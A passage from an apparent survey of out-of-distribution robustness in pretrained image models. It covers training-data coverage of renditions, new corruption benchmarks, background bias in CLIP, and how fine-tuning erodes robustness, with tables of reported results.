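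Domain contamination may explain why the second reference made so much difference. The team drew it from LAION by matching captions to ImageNet's class names, so it presumably contains renditions at about the same rate as LAION. A model that has learned to recognize renditions will then also do better on the reference test, so its score on sketches will no longer be surprising.

The pattern across datasets fits this explanation. Among ImageNet and LAION models, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 28% of the variation in accuracy on sketches, while accuracy on ImageNet and LAION together explained 94%. Among ImageNet models and models trained on YFCC's Flickr images, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 93%. One limitation Shi and colleagues list is that tests designed to be out-of-distribution for ImageNet may be less so for models trained on web data.

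### How far does variety help with an unseen style?

Learning to recognize sketches from photographs alone is hard. A model that has also seen paintings, clip art and infographics might do better, because it has had to learn what dogs have in common across several styles. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by training small CLIP models on data mixtures they controlled. They tested every model on the same set of sketches, from classes that all the models had at least seen in photographs.

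| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, with sketches of unrelated classes | 36.9% |
| The same, with sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles closed about 43% of the gap between the first and last rows, even though none of those models had trained on the sketch collection. Adding sketches of unrelated things closed about 70%. So variety in the training data does help models extrapolate somewhat, and a model can partly combine what it learned about sketches with what it learned about dogs. This may be why CLIP lost so little in the 2023 experiment, which left most other sketches in the training data.

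Partial coverage can also lower accuracy. When the training sketches showed only classes that were possible answers but were not being tested, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches at all. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned the shortcut of assigning every sketch to a class it had already seen sketched.

The failure was much worse for Quickdraw, a collection of very rough doodles. A model trained on doodles of some classes correctly classified 50.7% of new doodles of those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles of classes it had seen only in other styles, such as photographs and paintings. Doodles also shared fewer of the network's important units with other styles. The model seems to have learned to process doodles separately, so it could not apply what it had learned from the other styles to them. These models were trained on at most about 10 million images,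 so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) scored each test image by how closely its vector in OpenCLIP, a large pretrained model, matched the vector for its correct label. They then used a cut-off to separate images the model had learned well in pretraining from those it had learned poorly. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy averaged 79.0% on the first group and 48.1% on the second. Methods that tune the model on some domains and test it on another reached at best about 85% on the first group and 57% on the second.

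Part of the zero-shot gap follows from how the groups were defined, because OpenCLIP classifies images by the same kind of match. A low score also does not prove that similar images were missing from the training data, since some images are harder to classify. Even a model tuned on the target domain scored only 75.8% on the second group. But difficulty can't explain the results for wildlife cameras. On the poorly learned images from these cameras, OpenCLIP scored 4.5% and the best tuned method 24.9%, while a model trained on the same cameras scored 83.2%. The images contained the information needed to classify them, but neither web pretraining nor tuning on other cameras was enough to extract it.

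### Distortions that are rare on the web

Synthetic corruption tests have the same problem as tests of style. ImageNet-C's noise, blur and compression errors were new to models trained on clean ImageNet photographs, but they are common in pictures on the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found examples of ImageNet-C's types of corruption in LAION. They designed six new types that should be rare even there, and applied each at five strengths to ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair.

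The new test is about 70 from LAION on a standard measure of distance between image collections, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C. Its distortions probably appear to some extent on the web, which includes photo mosaics and glitch art, but they are clearly less familiar than ImageNet-C's.

The team also tested 19 people in a laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. In the table below, EVA is a very large pretrained image model and had the highest overall score. GPT-4o is a general model that OpenAI released in 2024, and the ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet. Guessing would score about 6%.

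| Distortion | Best human | EVA | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small pictures of matching colour replace the tiles | 58.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| Glitched: strips and colour channels shift sideways | 78.7% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Vertical lines: short line segments replace the image | 55.3% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 18.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard: squares alternate in brightness | 63.4% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 23.4% |
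| Geometric shapes: overlapping figures cover the object | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 21.2% |
| Stickers: patches of other images cover the object | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 19.9% |

Both pretrained models scored higher than the average person, who got 47.0%. A few years earlier, people were far ahead of the best models on distorted images. This is the strongest evidence that large pretrained models can cope with unfamiliar inputs, since training data coverage is unlikely to explain most of the result.

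The comparison between EVA and the ResNet-50 is weaker evidence about why they cope. EVA is also much larger and more accurate on undistorted images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. Two smaller models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, 85.4% and 85.5%, but the one pretrained on LAION scored 36.4% on LAION-C, while the one pretrained on an extended version of ImageNet scored 47.1%. These models differed in other ways too, including how finely they divide up an image, but the result shows that web-scale pretraining does not guarantee an advantage.

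The models may also succeed for reasons that would not help elsewhere. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues think models still get some of these images right by using the bits of background that show through, a spurious feature. People and models also tended to make mistakes on different images, so a model can match a person's average score and still fail in different situations.

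### Evidence from 2026

Many researchers still treat the old tests as new domains. In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) replaced both of CLIP's networks with a different design and reported better out-of-distribution robustness on five tests, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. They trained the compared models on the same 12 million web images, so the comparison between designs is fair. But they did not remove renditions from those images, so we can't tell from the scores how any of the models would do on a style absent from training.

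A more demanding test uses models that connect an image network to a language model through an adapter, a small network that translates between them. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes experiments in which the adapter's training data left out all image-text pairs for certain concepts, such as zebras. The image network and the language model may each already have learned these concepts. In every setup, including one with 7 billion parameters, the combined model still failed to detect them. In these experiments, training the two networks broadly but separately did not make up for the missing examples linking images to text.

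Results for video are more mixed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that zero-shot foundation models did very well when the visual style changed, but poorly on fine-grained actions in kitchen videos filmed from the cook's point of view. The best of them reached 39.7% on the kitchen videos, while models trained for the task and tested on an unseen domain reached 59.8% and 64.9%. This would fit the explanation that broad models do best on domains they have already seen, if their pretraining data include many cartoons and few first-person recordings of cooking, but the study did not count either.

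*Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports on 88 models for tables of data, each pretrained on a single dataset and tested on 107 others. The models did no better on datasets from their own subject area than on datasets from other areas. Some areas were better for pretraining whichever area the models were tested on. One likely reason is that these models receive labelled rows from the new table when they make a prediction, so pretraining mainly has to teach them how to use examples. Covering the subject matter in pretraining is therefore not always important, and the results for image styles may not hold for every kind of foundation model.

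### What coverage is worth

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* describes the robustness of web-trained models as an illusion of out-of-distribution generalization. That is a fair description of their extrapolation to renditions. But someone who needs to classify drawings still benefits from 41% accuracy rather than 18%, whatever the cause. Training on more kinds of input is a legitimate way to reduce the number that are unfamiliar to the model.

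The benefit depends on the user's inputs. If half were photographs and half renditions, each about as hard as those in the cleaned tests, the model trained only on photographs would get 28.8% right, and the mixed model, whose training images included 13 million renditions, would get 39.9%. If only a tenth were renditions, the figures would be 37.5% and 39.2%. The mixed model is more accurate overall as long as renditions make up more than about 3% of the inputs. For inputs unlike either kind of training image, such as the output of a new medical scanner, neither score is much of a guide to accuracy.

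Users can check coverage only if they can inspect the training data. Researchers could count the sketches in LAION because it is public, but they can't do so for CLIP's original training data. Otherwise, a good score on an established benchmark may reflect either coverage or extrapolation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goals or the form of interaction change. The practical alternative is to test the model on recent examples from the intended setting, and again when the cameras, customers or procedures change.

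## Which kinds of shift does pretraining fail to help with?

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell cats from dogs, using daytime photos in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. The classifier might fail to extrapolate to photos taken at night, because it was trained only on daytime ones. It might also fail on cats in gardens and dogs on sofas, even though the training data included some of each, because the bias in that data led it to rely on the setting.

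*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) uses this example to argue that pretraining can help with extrapolation but generally not with bias. It mainly studies broadly pretrained models fine-tuned on data for one task, so the bias it discusses is in the fine-tuning data.

### Why fine-tuning can override pretraining

Their argument starts from logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. In the cat and dog example, a positive total means "dog" and a negative total means "cat". Training looks for the weights w that minimize

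L(w) = Σ ln(1 + exp(−y · (w·x)))

where x is the list of features, y is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and the sum runs over the training photos. Pretraining affects only the weights that training starts from.

Training changes the weights in small steps. Each step is a sum of the training inputs, with each input multiplied by some number, so a feature that is zero in every training photo never has its weight changed. More generally, the weights can move only in directions that combinations of training inputs can produce. Within those directions, the loss has a single lowest point (assuming that it has a minimum at all), and training reaches it from any starting weights. The final weights are therefore

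ŵ = w* + (the part of the starting weights perpendicular to every training input)

where w* depends only on the task data. Pretraining can change how the model handles inputs with something new in them, but not how it handles new mixtures of familiar things.

In an invented example, a model tells dogs from cats by adding up two weighted features. Setting is +1 outdoors and −1 indoors, and ears are +1 if floppy and −1 if pointed. A positive total means dog and a negative total means cat. The training photos show equal numbers of each animal. The setting fits the animal (outdoors for dogs, indoors for cats) in 90% of them, and the ears fit (floppy for dogs, pointed for cats) in 80%, independently of each other. The best weights are then ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, for setting and ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.4, for ears. A floppy-eared dog on a sofa gets −2.2 + 1.4 = −0.8, so the model calls it a cat. Because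 setting always outweighs ears, the model is right 90% of the time on photos like its training data, but only 10% of the time if the link between animal and setting reverses. Pretraining makes no difference, because training brings the weights to 2.2 and 1.4 wherever they start.

Darkness is 0 in every training photo, so its weight stays at its starting value. If that value is 4, an indoor cat with pointed ears scores −2.2 − 1.4 + 4 = +0.4 at night, and the model classifies it as a dog. If pretraining on day and night photos has brought the weight close to zero, the score is about −3.6 and the model still classifies it as a cat.

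The theorem suggests what to look for in real models but doesn't prove how they behave, because large networks are not linear and developers often stop fine-tuning before the starting weights have lost all influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that very light fine-tuning preserved some robustness to a bias, but the resulting models were generally less accurate.

### Biased training data and unfamiliar images

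To test the idea, they made four altered versions of ImageNet. Two had biased training data. In one, half the training images had a colour tint specific to their class and the rest had a random tint, while every test image had a random tint. In the other, 500 of the classes made up 20% of the training data but 80% of the test data. In the remaining two versions, the test images had a feature that was absent from the training images. They were tinted in one version and upside down in the other.

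Fine-tuned CLIP and another pretrained model had substantial effective robustness to the new tints and the upside-down images, but almost none when the training data were biased. Changing the strength of the bias made little difference, except that pretraining helped somewhat when 90% of the training images had their class's tint. The team suggests that random tints were then so rare in training that they were almost new to the models. Earlier work found that pretrained language models can cope better with spurious correlations, and the team similarly suggests that this is because these models learn more from the few counterexamples in the data.

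Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example of biased fine-tuning in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They placed nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds, used one colour for 80% of the training images of each kind, and changed the colours in the test. Without fine-tuning, a CLIP ResNet-50 scored 69.7% with the original colours and 68.3% with the changed ones. After fine-tuning with CLIP's own contrastive method, it scored 95.7% with the original colours and 0.8% with the changed ones. Guessing would have given about 11%, so the fine-tuned model evidently relied almost completely on colour. Ordinary fine-tuning on labels did little better, at 94.4% and 5.3%.

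Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied natural shifts by comparing 78 models trained only on ImageNet with 55 pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some of the pretrained models had a lot of effective robustness on sketches. None had more than 1.8 points of it on ImageNetV2, even though the largest had a billion parameters and had trained on 2 billion image-text pairs.

They then used a classifier to divide each shifted test into images that could plausibly have come from ImageNet and those that looked unlike it. On sketches and renditions, pretraining helped much more with the unfamiliar images, even after an adjustment for difficulty. The estimates for familiar images are less certain because they rest on only 162 sketches and 588 renditions. On ImageNetV2, pretraining helped little with either group, probably because, as Recht and colleagues suggested, its images are slightly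 harder. If so, not every drop in accuracy is due to poor extrapolation or bias.

### Sixty-four images that beat a large dataset

If pretraining handles extrapolation, the fine-tuning data may not need to be large or varied, and developers can concentrate on removing its bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this with CelebA, a large set of celebrity photos, where the task was to tell blond hair from other hair. In the photos, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can score well by relying partly on gender. The team therefore also measured accuracy on the group where the model did worst, out of four: blond women, non-blond women, blond men and non-blond men.

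Models trained from scratch on CelebA had high overall accuracy but very low accuracy on the worst group. A CLIP model fine-tuned on the whole dataset was hardly more robust. The researchers then made a set of just 64 images from 32 photos of women and a copy of each with the hair colour edited, so the blond and non-blond images were otherwise almost the same. CLIP fine-tuned on these images had high overall accuracy and much better accuracy on the worst group than the trend predicted.

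Models trained from scratch on such images were also less biased, but they needed many more images to reach similar accuracy. CLIP also generalised better to men, who did not appear in the 64 images. This approach depends on knowing what the bias is, and hair colour is unusually easy to edit.

A second experiment combined pretraining with a method for correcting bias. Models were trained to classify satellite images from 2002 to 2012, then tested on images from 2016 and 2017 and scored by their accuracy in the region where they did worst. The correction method retrains only a network's last layer and gives each region equal weight. Pretraining and the correction each improved robustness, and using both improved it most. They mostly fixed different errors, as expected if they address different problems. However, the correction used validation images from outside the training distribution,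 so some of its benefit may have come from seeing more recent images.

### Biases learned from the web

Models can also pick up biases during pretraining, and these can survive fine-tuning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a model that was pretrained on ImageNet, which has a class for tennis balls, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which doesn't. A tennis ball in a picture affected this model's answers much more than it affected those of a model trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

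Wang and colleagues built a test called CounterAnimal to look for biases in CLIP. They collected recent wildlife photos from iNaturalist, a site where people record sightings of plants and animals, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran a CLIP model trained on LAION and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photos with the model's best background in an easy group and photos with its worst background in a hard group. The test covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photos and 5,926 hard ones. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

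These gaps are partly due to how the photos were selected, but other CLIP models had more trouble with the hard photos too. The hard backgrounds also tended to be rarer in web data. Among the 100 closest matches for polar bears in a LAION collection, the researchers counted 17 usable photos with snow and one with grass. There were exceptions, such as the arctic fox, which appeared on grass slightly more often than on its "easy" background of snow.

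ImageNet models lost less accuracy than CLIP models on the hard photos, so Wang and colleagues concluded that ImageNet models were more robust to these backgrounds. They then repeated the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of CLIP to produce a second test, CounterAnimal-I. The table gives accuracy on both tests. ViT-B/16 is a network design used with all three kinds of training data, and VGG-11 is an older, less accurate design.

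| Model | CounterAnimal, easy | CounterAnimal, hard | CounterAnimal-I, easy | CounterAnimal-I, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 85.1% | 66.6% |
| ImageNet VGG-11 | 73.4% | 56.1% | 73.8% | 46.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 73.1% | 56.6% | 73.5% | 56.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION | 73.1% | 52.2% | 73.7% | 53.2% |

On CounterAnimal, the ImageNet ViT-B/16's accuracy fell 10 points from the easy photos to the hard ones, while the CLIP models with the same design fell 17 and 21 points. But the ImageNet model was more accurate on the easy photos, which makes a smaller drop likely. VGG-11 is a fairer comparison because it matched the CLIP models on the easy photos. On the hard photos, it did about as well as OpenAI's CLIP and 4 points better than the LAION model. On CounterAnimal-I, both CLIP models were 7 to 10 points more accurate than VGG-11.

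Which kind of model looks more robust therefore depends on which model's mistakes were used to build the test. A test made from one model's errors will contain the cues that misled it, and models trained on similar data probably learned many of the same cues. The older ImageNet tests have this problem in reverse, most obviously ImageNet-A, which contains only images that an ImageNet model got wrong. In the table, CLIP's scores barely changed between the two tests, and its advantage over an equally accurate ImageNet model appeared only on the test built from an ImageNet model's errors. These results are not enough to conclude that CLIP is the more biased model.

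*From What to How* (2025) also found that the result depends on the type of error. CLIP models were more robust than linear classifiers to spurious visual cues, in tests that included 50 previously known dataset artifacts. They did much worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with images that contained text. Ambiguous names don't affect a classifier trained on numbered labels, because it never uses the names.

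More data did not reliably reduce CLIP's accuracy gap between easy and hard photos on CounterAnimal. For ViT-B/16, moving from 400 million LAION pairs to 2 billion narrowed the gap only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Larger networks did better, with a gap of 10.6 points for the largest one trained on the 2 billion pairs. Filtering the data more strictly also helped. For the mid-sized ViT-L/14, the gap was 16.0 points with the 2 billion LAION pairs and 9.4 with a more strictly filtered set of about 1 billion.

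Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, provide more recent evidence that CLIP relies on backgrounds. They report that, in two datasets of birds and cars with misleading backgrounds, CLIP's vectors for the background matched the class name better than its vectors for the object did. This is partly circular, because for these datasets they labelled the segment that matched the name less well as the object. The stronger evidence is that hiding the supposed background and discarding half of the image patches raised accuracy on the worst group by 26% for birds and 83% for cars, relative to its original level. The same treatment cut worst-group accuracy by 70% on another dataset, so hiding backgrounds does not always help.

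### Small objects and unusual viewpoints

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) question whether backgrounds explain most of the errors on CounterAnimal. They divided each image into regions and measured how much hiding each region weakened the image's match with the label CLIP had chosen. They counted an error as background-driven if the regions that mattered most were in the background. A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only about 6% and 7% of these errors were background-driven. In most of the others, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

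On these figures, background-driven errors account for little more than 1 point of the 14.5-point difference between the groups. But the method may underestimate the role of the background. If snow normally helps CLIP choose "polar bear", CLIP may label a polar bear on grass as another kind of bear. The region that best supports the wrong label would still be the bear, so the method would not count the error as background-driven.

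Easy and hard photos can also differ in pose, distance and angle, so Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR, a test that changes one factor at a time. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 different backgrounds. They then made 11 altered versions of each resulting image, bringing the total to 396,000. They tested 18 CLIP-type models, and the table shows the accuracy of a mid-sized one and the one with the highest average score.

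| Change to the image | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H (best model) |
|---|---|---|
| New background only | 62.2% | 65.2% |
| Also cropped | 62.3% | 65.7% |
| Also mirrored | 61.3% | 65.4% |
| Also rotated | 54.9% | 61.7% |
| Also upside down | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| Also at a different scale | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| Also from a different viewpoint | 30.3% | 36.7% |

Changes of scale and viewpoint reduced accuracy the most, by roughly 40 to 50% even for the best model, but they seem to do so for different reasons. For the ViT-L/14, the share of errors driven by the background rose from 16% to 30% when the scale changed, but only to 17% when the viewpoint changed. A small object gives the model less information, so the model relies more on the background. Larger networks were more accurate, but the background still drove 33% of the largest network's errors when the scale changed.

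Flaws in the image editing might have caused some of the errors. The supplement to the published version of *Concept Regions Matter* (2026) reports that people rated the edited images 4.86 out of 5 on average for how well they preserved the object. COVAR shows where CLIP models are weak, but it included no narrow specialists, so it doesn't show that specialists would do better.

### New wildlife cameras

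Even when pretraining helps with a shift, adding much more of it may not help further. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied this in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, using iWildCam, a collection of photos from automatic wildlife cameras. They fine-tuned models on about 130,000 photos of 182 species, then tested them on new photos from the same cameras and on photos from cameras in other places. They scored each species separately and averaged the scores, so rare animals counted as much as common ones.

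Models pretrained on ImageNet were much more robust to new cameras than models trained on iWildCam alone. The researchers also fine-tuned CLIP models pretrained on 15 million or 400 million image-text pairs, and all of them fell on the same trend line as the ImageNet models. Even a CLIP model with over 300 times as much pretraining data was no more robust to new cameras than an ImageNet model with the same score on familiar ones. The researchers describe the CLIP experiment as preliminary, and it involved only five models.

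Experiments with smaller pretraining sets suggest why. Pretraining on just 25,000 images gave a noticeable gain, though 5,000 gave almost none. Pretraining on ImageNet's objects made models as robust as pretraining on its animals, even though the task was to recognize animals. Computer-generated fractals were less effective but still better than no pretraining. Most of the benefit for this task may therefore come from general visual features that models can learn from a moderate number of photographs. CLIP's large gains on drawings came from drawings in its training data, which would help little with wildlife cameras.

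Other tasks gave different results. Ramanujan and colleagues compared models with and without ImageNet pretraining on many pairs of image styles, and for most pairs the two sets followed similar trends. They also note that pretraining gives fine-tuned models no such benefit on one set of satellite images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did find a benefit on the same images, but they measured accuracy on the worst region. For satellite images, whether pretraining appears to help may depend on the measure as well as the shift.

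## Does the robustness survive when a general model is tuned for one task?

Many of today's narrow specialists began as general models. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the standard way to adapt language models to a new domain, such as biomedicine, finance or law. So a developer who wants a specialist often has to decide how far to narrow a general model, rather than which kind of model to build. Pretraining can leave a tuned model more robust than one trained from scratch, as it did for wildlife cameras, but the tuned model may still be less robust than the general model it came from.

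### What tuning gains and loses

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, OpenAI's researchers fitted a new last layer to ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the five shifted tests fell from 73.3% to 71.8%. The fitted classifier did better on ImageNetV2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's, and worse on the other four.

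Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tested image classifiers after every pass through the tuning data. Some were pretrained on ImageNet, others on larger collections, including JFT, a Google dataset of 300 million images. During tuning, the pretrained models' effective robustness rose, peaked and then faded, even as their accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images kept rising. Models trained from scratch never had much effective robustness.

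Effective robustness can fall while shifted accuracy rises because the baseline rises too. For ImageNetV2, Andreassen and colleagues fitted the line

logit(shifted accuracy) = 0.9225 · logit(ordinary accuracy) − 0.4896

Suppose a model halfway through tuning scores 70% on ImageNet and 62% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 57.2% on ImageNetV2, so the model has 4.8 points of effective robustness. If it finishes tuning at 85% and 75.2%, it is on the line and has no effective robustness, even though its ImageNetV2 score has risen by 13.2 points.

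The CLIP result is worse for users because accuracy itself fell on the shifted data. The results probably differ because CLIP could already classify ImageNet's objects before tuning, whereas most of the models in the other study started with an untrained last layer and had to learn the classes.

By the end of tuning, a large model pretrained on JFT had no effective robustness left on ImageNetV2, but it kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve more of it. In one, they mixed ImageNet pictures back in while tuning an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10. The model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 63%, compared with 39% when tuned without those pictures. Its effective robustness was no higher, however, so staying accurate on the old task was evidently not enough to preserve robustness.

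### How tuning can distort pretrained features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a mechanism by which tuning can make a model worse on unfamiliar inputs. A pretrained network turns an image into a list of features, and a last layer turns the features into an answer. Developers who tune a model for new classes usually give it a new last layer with random weights. If they then train all the layers at once, the features change to suit a last layer that is still wrong. The features change only for inputs like those in the tuning data, so the finished last layer no longer fits the features of unfamiliar inputs.

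A small invented example shows the effect. Each input has two numbers, a and b, and the right answer is a + b. Pretraining has already produced the perfect feature, a + b, so the last layer only has to multiply it by 1. In the tuning data, however, b is always 0, and the last layer's weight starts at 0. If training adjusts the feature and the last layer together in very small steps, it ends with

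answer = 0.79 × (1.27a + b)

This is correct whenever b is 0, because 0.79 × 1.27 is about 1. But when a = 0 and b = 10, the output is 7.9 instead of 10. If training had not changed the feature, the last layer's weight would have reached 1 and every answer would have been right.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. When the pretrained features are good and the shift is large, tuning the whole network does worse on unfamiliar inputs than fitting the last layer alone, and stopping training early does not fix it. Their remedy is to fit the last layer with the features frozen, then tune the whole network. Because the last layer is nearly right when full tuning begins, the features change much less.

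They tested all three methods on real networks, including CLIP. In the DomainNet test, shown in the table, models tuned on sketches had to recognize photographs, clip art and paintings. CIFAR-10.1 is a close copy of the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Test | Whole network | Last layer only | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images, average of 6 datasets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Shifted images, average of 10 datasets | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
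| DomainNet, shifted | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

Tuning the whole network gave accuracy 7 points lower under distribution shift than fitting only the last layer. But full tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, where the new images closely resemble the old ones, as the theory predicts. The two-stage method roughly matched or beat the better of the other two on nearly every test.

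Distorted features can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier that OpenAI's researchers fitted to CLIP's frozen features still lost accuracy under shift. The last layer must have come to rely on cues that work better on ImageNet than elsewhere.

### Averaging the tuned and untuned models

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, avoided the random last layer altogether. They started tuning from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, whose last layer already works, and the model still lost robustness. Their remedy, called WiSE-FT, is to average each weight in the tuned model with the same weight in the original:

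θ = (1 − α)θ_zero-shot + αθ_tuned

Here θ stands for all the model's weights. An α of 0 gives the original model, 1 gives the tuned one, and 0.5 gives an equal mixture. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the original or the tuned model.

Averaging two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives a useless model. It works here because the tuned network started as a copy of the original and stayed close enough to it that averages of the two are also accurate. The two models also make different mistakes. In a simpler version that tuned only the last layer, the original model tended to be more confident on shifted images and the tuned one on ordinary images, so each had more influence where it was more reliable.

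| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Average of five shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 73.4% |
| Last layer tuned | 85.2% | 75.8% | 72.6% |
| Whole network tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 68.6% |
| Whole network tuned, then averaged (α = 0.5) | 86.8% | 79.5% | 76.9% |

The averaged model beat both the original and the tuned model on all three measures, but recovered only part of CLIP's effective robustness. On the ImageNetV2 line above, the zero-shot model has about 5.8 points, the fully tuned model has none and the averaged model has 1.8.

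WiSE-FT also helped with shifts unrelated to ImageNet. It scored 6.2 points higher than ordinary tuning on images from new wildlife cameras and 3.5 points higher on satellite images, while scoring at most 0.3 points lower on familiar images.

The same study found that a developer may not notice the loss of robustness. Two tuning runs that differed only in step size were within 0.3 points of each other in accuracy on ImageNet, but differed by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. A developer who picked the run with the best ImageNet accuracy could therefore end up with a much more brittle model.

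### Larger pretraining sets and larger losses

Most of these experiments tuned models on large datasets, which many developers don't have. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) introduces ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark for tuning on smaller datasets. It uses eight shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and ObjectNet. The researchers tune a model on one version, test it on the other seven, and repeat this with each version as the tuning set.

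The table covers one network design, ViT-B/16. All four models had also trained on ImageNet before the experiment. The "before" column gives their average accuracy on the eight sets, and the other columns show how much each of three methods changed accuracy on the sets not used for tuning.

| Pretraining data | Before | Whole network | Last layer only | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 42.7% | +1.3 | +0.7 | +3.6 |
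| ImageNet-21K, 14 million images | 57.8% | −5.5 | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 60.6% | −38.0 | −2.0 | −18.1 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 61.5% | −38.1 | −2.0 | −21.6 |

The LAION model started almost 19 points ahead of the ImageNet model, but after whole-network tuning it scored about 23%, while the ImageNet model scored 44%. Kumar's two-stage method barely helped, with a loss of 37.1 points, and WiSE-FT prevented less than half of the loss.

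The size of the collapse depends heavily on how the model is tuned. Hwang and colleagues used the same settings for every model in the table, and those settings seem to have suited the web-trained models poorly. With a different training algorithm and a much smaller step size, the LAION model lost only 4.8 points, although the two web-trained models were still the worst at keeping their robustness. When only the last layer was tuned, the LAION model remained the most accurate of the four, at about 59.5%.

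Only CLIP-type models collapsed, and those pretrained on more data lost more. For ViT-B/32, a similar network that divides images into larger patches, the loss grew from 7.3 points with 100 million LAION pairs to 23.8 with 400 million and 33.0 with 2 billion. The researchers could not explain why. The models weren't simply overfitting, and freezing the layer that changed most during tuning made the loss slightly larger. Small tuning sets were a major factor, so the danger is greatest for developers with little data, who also have the most reason to start from a large pretrained model.

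### Specialists given the wrong task

A tuned model can fail on a different task, or on unfamiliar inputs to its own task. The first kind of failure is common in tuned language models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared publicly available fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen, two families of open language models, with the models they came from. Most scored lower overall, and general ability fell by an average of more than 9 points in each family. Tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the tuning data are harmless.

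The clearest measurements come from customer support. For *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) trained more than 200 versions of 13 open language models on tasks such as answering questions and summarizing conversations. The table shows scores for one of these models, Qwen3-8B, before and after tuning as a chatbot that must decide when to answer, ask a follow-up question or use a tool. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how many words the output shares with a reference answer.

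| Task | Untuned model | Chatbot specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies (its own task) | 29.4 | 42.3 |
| Question answering | 49.0 | 18.1 |
| Dialogue summaries | 38.2 | 14.4 |

The specialist gained 13 points on its own task and lost 31 and 24 on the others. Some of this loss may occur because a specialist that has learned one output format keeps using it on other tasks. A model tuned to label the outcome of a call scored below 5 on every writing task. By contrast, models tuned to summarize meetings or to list follow-up tasks, which both require writing about a conversation, did about as well on each other's task as the untuned model.

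A company can prevent most off-task failures by routing each request to the specialist trained for it. Laskar and colleagues recommend specialists only where this routing is reliable. A company can also tune one model on all the tasks together. For Qwen3-8B, this gave scores within 2 points of the four separate specialists on each public task.

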